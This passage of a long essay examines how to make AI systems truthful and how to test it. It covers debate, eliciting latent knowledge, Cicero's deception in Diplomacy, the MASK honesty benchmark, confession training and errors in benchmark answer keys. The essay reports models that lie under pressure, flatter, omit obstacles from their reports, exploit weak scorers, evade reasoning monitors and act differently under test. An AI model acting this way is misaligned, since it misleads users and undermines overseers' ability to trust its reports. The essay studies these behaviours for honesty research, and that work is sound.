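But an honest Alice with 1,000 correct steps could face the same 37%, because it is hard to show that any single step is 100% certain rather than 99.9%. The guarantee therefore requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences, and many long chains of reasoning do depend on them.

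Debate may not be enough even when both sides play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves, with an example, that the judge can still make many mistakes when each debater minimises its worst-case losses. In the same example, the judge made few mistakes when the debaters instead minimised regret, meaning how far they fell short of the best strategy available to them.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

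Developers could also do without a judge and reward a model for giving answers that fit together. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that moderate coffee drinking protects the heart, and a 60% probability that it doesn't. The two should add up to 100%, so training could penalise the squared excess:

$$(0.7 + 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.09 .$$

The penalty disappears if the model changes its answers to 70% and 30%, 40% and 60%, or 5% and 95%. Unlike the Brier score, the formula doesn't include the outcome, so it can't favour the true answer over the false one.

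A model's answers to related questions can also be checked against each other. Iterated amplification partly does this by training the model's answer to a question to agree with its answers to the subquestions. Irving and colleagues suggest improving it by training a questioner to find subquestions that expose contradictions. This could correct a model that knows a fact in one context but gets it wrong in another, provided that training resolves the contradiction in favor of the correct answer.

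A set of beliefs can be consistent and still false. A model could date every king of an ancient dynasty 20 years too late, and the kings would still reign in the right order, the lengths of their reigns would add up, and no son would be older than his father. Questions about how the dates fit together would not reveal the error. Irving and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this problem. If debaters earned a shared reward for honesty, they could agree on lies that sound consistent, which is one reason to make them opponents.

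Adding more models as judges may not help either. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three model judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. Discussion can make this worse. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that models' answers grow more alike as they debate and read the same arguments, so each vote adds less independent information.

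### With some claims checkable, and with none

Debate can help a judge catch many more errors with the same amount of checking. Suppose a wrong answer rests on 50 claims, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one against a reliable source. Choosing a claim at random would catch 2% of such answers. If an opponent can identify the false claim half the time, the judge would catch 50%. One correction can then lead to others. If astronomers can date an eclipse recorded in one king's reign, that date reveals the 20-year error, and the model has to shift every other king's dates as well to keep them consistent.

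When the judge can't check anything, the verdict depends on what the judge already believes and how well each side argues. Debate may still help, as it did for the people in Carro and colleagues' study, but those debaters were arguing about established facts that at least one of them could have learned from its training text. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute raised a related objection to the 2024 experiments, telling Quanta Magazine that their questions had clearly right and wrong answers, while many real questions are less clear.

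If the models and the judge have learned the same mistake, a debater that challenges the mistake will usually lose, and training will discourage it from trying again. The results of finished games showed that AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences worked, but the only result this debater gets is the judge's decision.

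## Why might a system that knows better still not tell the truth?

A debater that has learned not to challenge a shared mistake may still contain the information that would correct it. Learning from outcomes can give a system better information than people have, but people benefit only if the system states it. The system may have no way to express what it knows. Training may also reward the truth no more than other answers, or reward the system for saying something else. Here, a system "knows" something if it contains information that it uses or that somebody could extract, whether or not it has beliefs as people do.

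### Chess ideas that AlphaZero had no way to explain

AlphaZero outputs moves and an estimate of the result, so it can't explain a plan. Its network nevertheless contains ideas that chess players would recognise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tests for them with probes, which are simple models that predict features of a position, such as how much space White controls, from the network's internal values. It reports that the probes could recover many human concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

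A probe of this kind can find only ideas that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people might lack. They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal values and found that direction using the plans from AlphaZero's search. They kept an idea only if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another program could learn it from examples.

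They then tested four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700. Each tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Found AlphaZero's move before | Found AlphaZero's move after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king, so in one line it made sense to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever.

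The percentages come from a small sample, with about 13 of 52 answers correct before and 24 of 52 after. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of what a system knows even when it has no way to state it, at least if they are among the best in the world at the subject.

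Extracting everything a system knows could be much harder. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a more powerful successor to AlphaFold and a second model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. They think the second model could plausibly cost significantly more to train.

### Two reporters with the same score

Language models can express what they know in words. Christiano and colleagues ask how developers could train such a system to do so truthfully, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking.

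In one example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond, using plans too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each plan, and people approve plans whose forecast looks good. But a thief could replace the diamond with a fake. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond because of the fake, it must have represented the theft somewhere.

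The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the scene into words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

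| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it openly | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief left a perfect fake | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Suppose the developers train on 1,000 cases like the first two. Both reporters score 1,000, so training gives no reason to prefer the translator. Now suppose ten of the next 100 cases involve a perfect fake. The translator is right about all 100 and the simulator about 90, but people checking the answers against the video would mark all of the simulator's answers right and ten of the translator's wrong.

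Suppose 20 of the training cases involved a fake that nobody noticed, and people therefore labelled them "Yes". The simulator still scores 1,000 and the translator scores 980, so training favours the simulator. If the developers had instead opened the vault after each case and recorded what they found, the translator would have scored 1,000 and the simulator 980. Training on outcomes favours the translator on the questions that people get wrong, as long as somebody can measure the answer.

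Even a system scored against measurements can learn to predict the instrument's reading instead of the truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. One day the station's wind gauge jams and shows no wind. An AI scored against another station's observations does best to estimate the wind from the remaining measurements, whereas one scored against the jammed gauge does best to say there is no wind.

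Friedl and colleagues call a system an "evaluation simulator" if it predicts what its evaluator will conclude, whether or not the evaluator is a person. They prove that idealised agents, which perform optimally however their environment changes, always become evaluation simulators if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern. They also prove that training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

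An engineer could correctly label thousands of simple programs as working or broken. A model trained on the labels might learn to recognise broken programs, or to predict the engineer's verdict. Both would give the same answers until someone submits a program whose fault the engineer would miss.

The second result applies to training that selects agents only by their behaviour and doesn't favour any among those that behave equally well. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and these may include honest ones. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* dissents along these lines, arguing that rewards strengthen particular circuits in a network, so an imperfect reward doesn't by itself rule out an honest reporter.

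### Attempts to tell the reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas by alternating between two roles. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would still produce the wrong reporter. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and gave out $274,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. These are some of the ideas from the report and the contest:

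| Proposal | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|
| Have a person secretly tamper with the vault and label the result | It simulates someone who checks for every trick a person could invent |
| Use AI assistants to teach the labellers more | The predictor may contain things that people can't learn at a reasonable cost |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating from a huge predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person |
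| Reward answers that vary even when the video is the same | It varies its answers at random |
| Reward answers that help another AI | It hides useful information in the wording |
| Require similar situations to get similar answers | The predictor may store very different situations in similar ways, as when one "not" reverses a sentence |

None of these failures happened in an experiment. The researchers reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case that defeats it, because they want one that works however capable the system becomes. Some of the rejected methods might work well on present models. Christiano and colleagues hoped in December 2021 for significant progress within a year, but Friedl and colleagues still offered no solution in 2026.

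Experiments suggest that language models contain usable information about what is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that they improve at this as they grow. It also cites a 2022 method by Burns, Ye and colleagues that looks inside a network for a direction separating true statements from false ones, without using labels. The method relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values. But a typical person's beliefs about a statement and its negation are also opposed, so this check alone can't show whether the method has found what the model knows or what it predicts a person would believe.

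*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. After training, people ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No training example can come from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator available.

### Cicero, which had to talk and to win

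The game Diplomacy shows what can happen when a system can tell the truth but its training rewards something else. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, an agent that plays the full version of the game, in which players negotiate by private message. One part of Cicero planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*.

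Meta tried to make Cicero honest through its training data. According to a student essay by Bobak, Meta chose messages from human games that matched what the sender then did. Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful.

Peter Park, a researcher who studies AI deception, doubted this because Cicero had finished in the top 10% of a tournament against people. He and his colleagues went through the data Meta had released and found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players", he told Courthouse News. They accused it of planning deception in advance, breaking deals and telling outright falsehoods. Meta's original article had flagged none of these cases, according to the LessWrong post *We need to talk about Cicero*. Meta replied to the *New York Post* (reprinted on the blog Prophecy Update, 2024) that its models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy",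 whose rules allow lying.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. The language model learned from its training data to write messages that matched a plan, but the planner chose moves for their value in the game. If a better move appeared on the next turn, the choice of training data would not make Cicero keep its earlier promise. This would explain broken deals, but not deception planned in advance.

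Cicero's strength may not have come from lying. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes a separate study of 24 games and about 200 hours of play against people. The study found that Cicero's wins came more from strategy than from communication, in which it still lagged behind human players.

### Testing what a model says under pressure

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Testers ask the model three times, in neutral terms, for a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. A separate prompt creates a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. If the model's answer there contradicts its belief, it counts as a lie, even if the belief is wrong.

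*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* lists six forms of this pressure. Some prompts ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. Others test whether it defends a falsehood it told earlier, contradicts a well-known fact, or hides from a user facts it received in private instructions.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

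The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers count in a model's favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4% on this measure. But no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27%. The automatic scoring agreed with hand scoring only 86.4% of the time.

Many of the benchmark's prompts are requests to help someone else mislead an audience. A model that writes a false press release on request may be too obedient, which is a different fault from deceiving the user. The benchmark builds the intent to mislead into its examples and has no separate test for it.

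### Honesty results in 2026

Developers now report such tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing. hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, summarises Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on SimpleQA Verified | About 46% | 70.2% |
| Honest about false premises in questions | 76.0% | 80.0% |
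| MASK honesty score | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Accuracy rose a great deal while honesty under pressure stayed the same, though the MASK score had little room to rise. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a press report, gives a slightly lower score for another model, apparently also from MASK. Both scores are far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. This fits Ren and colleagues' view that honesty depends more on developers' training choices than on a model's size. But two-thirds of the MASK examples are public, so the higher scores could also come from training on similar examples.

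MASK tests only for false statements, but a model can also mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company's two new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

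High accuracy can hide the same problem. *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded up to then on a test by the company Artificial Analysis, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. This means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time and declined the rest. Out of 100 questions, it would have answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and declined about 6. The wrong answers weren't necessarily lies, since the model may not have recognised that it was guessing.

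A system may also behave differently in tests than in use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal values could largely distinguish tests from real conversations, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Flattery and stated reasoning

A model that flatters its user behaves like a human simulator that simulates that user. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that always says what its questioner is likely to believe. When asked for a superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on a group the questioner dislikes, which delights the questioner.

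Real models do adjust their answers to their audience, according to earlier studies that Ren and colleagues cite. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed how a reward based on approval can encourage this. Developers can reduce flattery, but that doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. A reward for disagreeing with users would be no better a guide to the truth than a reward for agreeing with them. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 flatters markedly less than its predecessor but is excessively discouraging or dismissive slightly more often.

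The reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not reveal what it takes to be true, because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't train the model to explain that answer truthfully, as ether0's partly garbled reasoning showed. A common test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning.

A model's reasoning sometimes includes doubts that its answer leaves out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that its word counts might not be exact, but still labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" in the letter, as though it had met the requirement. Developers can monitor reasoning for such signs, but this may become less reliable, since GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, according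 to OpenAI's card.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

AlphaFold 2 is a hopeful precedent because it learned to estimate its own errors from measured ones. It had a separate output for confidence, and training did not penalize a low score if the predicted structure really was poor. A language model could have a similar output for admitting faults.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the developers ask it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model gains by admitting that it cheated. In the letter example, the model admitted in its confession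 that the word counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model broke its instructions. If 4.4% is a share of all answers, and the model broke its instructions in half of them, it failed to admit about 9% of its violations. OpenAI says that most of these unadmitted violations came from genuine confusion, such as over ambiguous instructions, and that its experiments were small.

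In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The main answers increasingly exploited the weak scorer, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more honest. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had broken its instructions, apparently because telling the truth was the easiest way to score well on the confession.

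OpenAI says that this training doesn't need ground truth about whether the model complied. It argues that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. This is plausible when the evidence is in the conversation, as in the letter example, because a scorer can count the words in a sentence or see that a program skipped its tests.

Confessions also help only after a model has misbehaved, and models differ widely in how often they misbehave. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score in 25 scenarios by exploiting a gap in the evaluation instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

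For claims about the world, the remedy needs a ground truth. Suppose a model outputs the claim that moderate coffee drinking protects the heart, followed by a confession that its confidence is 60%. Nothing in the conversation shows whether that is its real confidence, or whether that confidence is justified. A scorer could judge only whether the confession sounds candid, and a human simulator would score well by admitting the doubts the scorer expects.

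Developers could score a language model's stated confidence on medical questions that trials have since settled, which would serve the same purpose as AlphaFold's measured structures. Whether the model would then report its real confidence about coffee depends on how well accurate reporting carries over to questions nobody has settled.

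## How could anyone tell that a model is more truthful than people?

Experts write the answer keys for most tests, so a truthful model loses marks wherever the key is wrong.

If experts write an answer key and 10% of its answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, and a model that gives the same answers as the experts scores 100%. No model can score above 90% on such a test without repeating some of the experts' mistakes.

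The test can also misjudge less extreme cases. Suppose the expert who wrote the key made ten mistakes in 100 questions. A model that is right on 95, with errors unrelated to the key's, matches the key on about 86. A second expert is right on only 90 but makes eight of the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because they studied the same textbooks. The second expert matches the key on 96 questions and so appears much more accurate than the model.

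### Errors in widely used answer keys

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that developers have long used to compare language models across academic subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked samples of it and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions had errors, and 30% had the wrong answer in the key. Models sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key, which may mean they had memorised the questions. Corrected keys can also disagree. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) also corrected MMLU's high school mathematics questions, and its corrections differed slightly from the earlier ones on the 100 questions that both papers checked.

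Errors in the answer key can also make the wrong model look best. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten standard test sets. On the wrongly labelled examples, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models, but the corrected labels less often. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), correcting a set of database-query problems changed the ranking of the methods tested on it.

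Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, shows how a test's design can let in questions with wrong answer keys. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors accepted questions only if leading models failed them, and a model that answers correctly is marked as failing when the key is wrong. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers then chose among them.

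A model is marked wrong on almost every question with a wrong answer key, so the filter raises the share of these questions. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the model gives the true answer 80% of the time. It fails 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the other 50. Of the roughly 240 questions the filter keeps, about 21% have wrong keys, up from 5%. If the model were right 95% of the time, more than half of the questions kept would have wrong keys. Human reviewers have to remove these, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify each solution in full.

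FutureHouse, which built ether0, used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set of vetted questions. The exam's organisers estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and at 15.4% for the whole exam. The 15.4% estimate is based on 200 questions, so its margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Part of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from the method, since the 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. But a dissenting expert can also be wrong, and in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper that the others had missed.

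The organisers removed or revised questions, paid people to report errors, and promised a regularly updated version. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went further. They kept 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Questions with a changed wording or answer, original | The same questions, corrected |
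|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from last of these three to first. The models' confidence rose after Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty wording, so unusually low confidence may help locate bad questions. But language models proposed and checked some of the repairs, with experts making the final decisions. If those experts leaned towards answers that several models agreed on, scores would have risen even where the original key was right. The researchers work at Alibaba, which had models in the comparison.

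### Measuring, waiting and investigating

A blind test scored by measurement, such as CASP, does not rely on an answer key written by experts, who can be wrong. It can show that a model beats the best people if people enter too. But it covers only things that somebody is able and willing to measure.

Testing a model's forecasts by waiting for events to happen, as ForecastBench does, takes little effort, but it takes hundreds or thousands of questions to detect small differences in skill. The test also works only for questions whose answers become known while people still care about the model.

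Many claims about history, science or medicine have no upcoming result to check them against. For these, testers can carefully investigate the cases where the model and the experts disagree. In some of them, the experts are wrong. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), people had labelled short texts as arguments for or against something, or as neither. The researchers reviewed 35 of o3-mini's supposed errors and 31 of GPT-4o's, and found that the human label was wrong in 10 and 13 of them respectively. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing how models had replied.

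In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of review improves an answer key. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among these, including 120 they had altered to make them false. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, so they must have accepted many of the false ones.

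An AI program then checked the same claims. Where it disagreed with a specialist, the specialist compared its evidence with their own and decided whether to change the verdict. After three rounds with increasingly strong programs, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. When the researchers simulated reviewing only a random quarter of the disagreements in each round, accuracy reached 76.2%.

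In the first round, the program misled specialists into dropping a correct verdict on 2.8% of the hidden claims. On another 11.2%, the specialist and the program were both wrong, and none of those verdicts improved. The method only re-examines a verdict when the specialist and the program disagree, and its evidence comes from published work, so it can correct an expert's oversight but not a mistake the whole literature shares. Building a set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. Running a new experiment to settle a claim would cost far more.

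### Contradictions that need no answer key

Testers can find some errors without knowing the correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related that way. If they aren't, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

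Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that is much stronger than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, before and after these changes. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then a 0% chance after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

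Eight times as much search made these failures only three to seven times rarer. A program designed to look for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasts that nobody could yet score. They asked, for example, whether women would hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035, and separately whether they would hold half or fewer. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of such pairs for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5. In some forecasts, sporting records got worse in later years, which is impossible because a record can only improve.

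A contradiction between forecasts costs accuracy whatever happens. If a model gives 40% to a female majority and 80% to the opposite, the total is 0.2 too high. Lowering both by 0.1 gives 30% and 70%. If women win a majority, the two squared errors add up to 1.00 before the change and 0.98 after it. If they don't, the sums are 0.20 and 0.18. In general, if the two probabilities add up to $1+d$, splitting the excess equally improves the combined score by

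$$\frac{d^2}{2}$$

under either outcome. The size of a model's contradictions therefore gives a minimum for its avoidable error.

The minimum may be far below the actual error, because a model can be consistently wrong. A model that passes one check may also still fail others. When researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of large contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded questions were no more consistent than before. Failing a check doesn't show that a model is worse than people either, since Leela fails and still beats every human player. To compare models with people, testers would have to give people the same checks.

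| Test | What it can show | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test with later measurement | Who is closer to the measured answer | A measurement per question | Whatever nobody measures |
| Waiting for events | Who forecasts better | Time and many questions | Distant events and settled facts |
| Investigating disagreements | Who is right when the two sides differ | Hours to months of work per case | Errors both sides share |
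| Consistency checks | That some answers are wrong | Mostly computing | Errors that fit together |

### A test of general truthfulness

A test built from these parts could use true-or-false claims, so that exactly one side is right in every disagreement. Testers would draw the claims at random from questions people ordinarily ask. They would keep the ones a model gets "right", because removing them would raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. They would also add claims about future events and about results due soon, such as those of a registered medical trial or a planned replication of an experiment. The model would have to answer before any result was public.

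Testers should compare the model with the strongest human judges available, which means specialists in each subject, working in small groups with the same sources as the model, enough time, and pay that depends on accuracy. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that one specialist working alone is too weak a standard. Before seeing the other's answers, each side would record a verdict on each claim and a probability, which would let testers compare Brier scores as well. Testers would present each claim in several wordings, including its opposite, and sometimes as a user who plainly wants a particular answer.

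For the accuracy comparison, testers need to investigate only the disagreements. If the two sides give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, and the difference between their scores stays the same. With $N$ claims, of which the model wins $m$ disagreements and the experts win $h$, the model's lead in accuracy is

$$\frac{m-h}{N}.$$

If the two sides were equally good, the model would win about half of the disagreements, with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ independent cases. For a true winning share $w$ to be two standard errors above half, the test needs

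$$n = \frac{1}{(w-0.5)^2}$$

disagreements. That is 16 if the model wins 75% of them, 100 if it wins 60%, and 400 if it wins 55%. Chance would still hide the lead about half the time, so testers should roughly double these numbers. A model that wins 60% then needs about 200 disagreements. If the two sides disagree on one claim in ten, that takes 2,000 claims, and the model's overall lead would be only 2 percentage points. At ten hours per investigation, the work would take 2,000 hours, before any new experiments.

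Judges who settle the disagreements should not have answered the claims themselves and should not know which verdict came from the model. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple version. Two judges assessed answers without knowing where they came from, and could search for evidence. They disagreed on 202 of 1,490 cases, and a third judge decided those. For claims on which experts hold firm views, a vote among other experts would bring back the original problem. Judges would instead need evidence that neither side had when it answered, such as a new measurement, the original documents or a repeated study, and they should agree beforehand on what would settle each claim.

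Random errors by judges narrow the measured gap between the model and the experts. If judges are wrong 10% of the time in either direction, a model that is right in 60 of 100 disagreements is judged right in 58. Bias towards the experts can reverse the result. If judges wrongly reject the model in 30% of the cases where it is right, and never make the opposite mistake, it is judged right in only 42. Testers could measure this bias by planting disagreements whose answers they already know, as Huang and colleagues did with false claims.

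Some investigations will fail to settle who was right. Suppose the judges settle 140 of 200 disagreements and the model was right in 84 of them (60%). The model's share of all 200 would be 42% if the experts were right in every unsettled case, and 72% if the model was. The testers should publish that whole range, because the cases that are hardest to settle may differ from the rest.

### What the test would still miss

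The test could find the model ahead even if both sides shared many false beliefs, because shared errors don't affect the comparison. Testers could also investigate a random sample of the claims on which the two sides agree. Even if they found no errors in 100 of these claims, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

It also couldn't directly measure accuracy on claims that nobody can settle. Testers could group the claims by how much work they took to settle and check whether the model's advantage shrinks as the work increases. If the model was right in 65% of the disagreements that took an hour to settle, 58% of those that took a week, and 51% of those that needed a new experiment, its advantage on claims nobody can settle would be doubtful. A steady 60% would be more encouraging, but applying it to those claims would still be an extrapolation.

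Drawing the test claims from real use makes it harder for a model to recognise the test and behave differently, but the model might still do so. An average over many subjects could also hide a subject, such as medicine, in which people should still trust specialists rather than the model.

A large trial or replication can take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Testers could save a copy of the model and score it when the results arrive, but its score would be evidence about the training method rather than about the model people are using.
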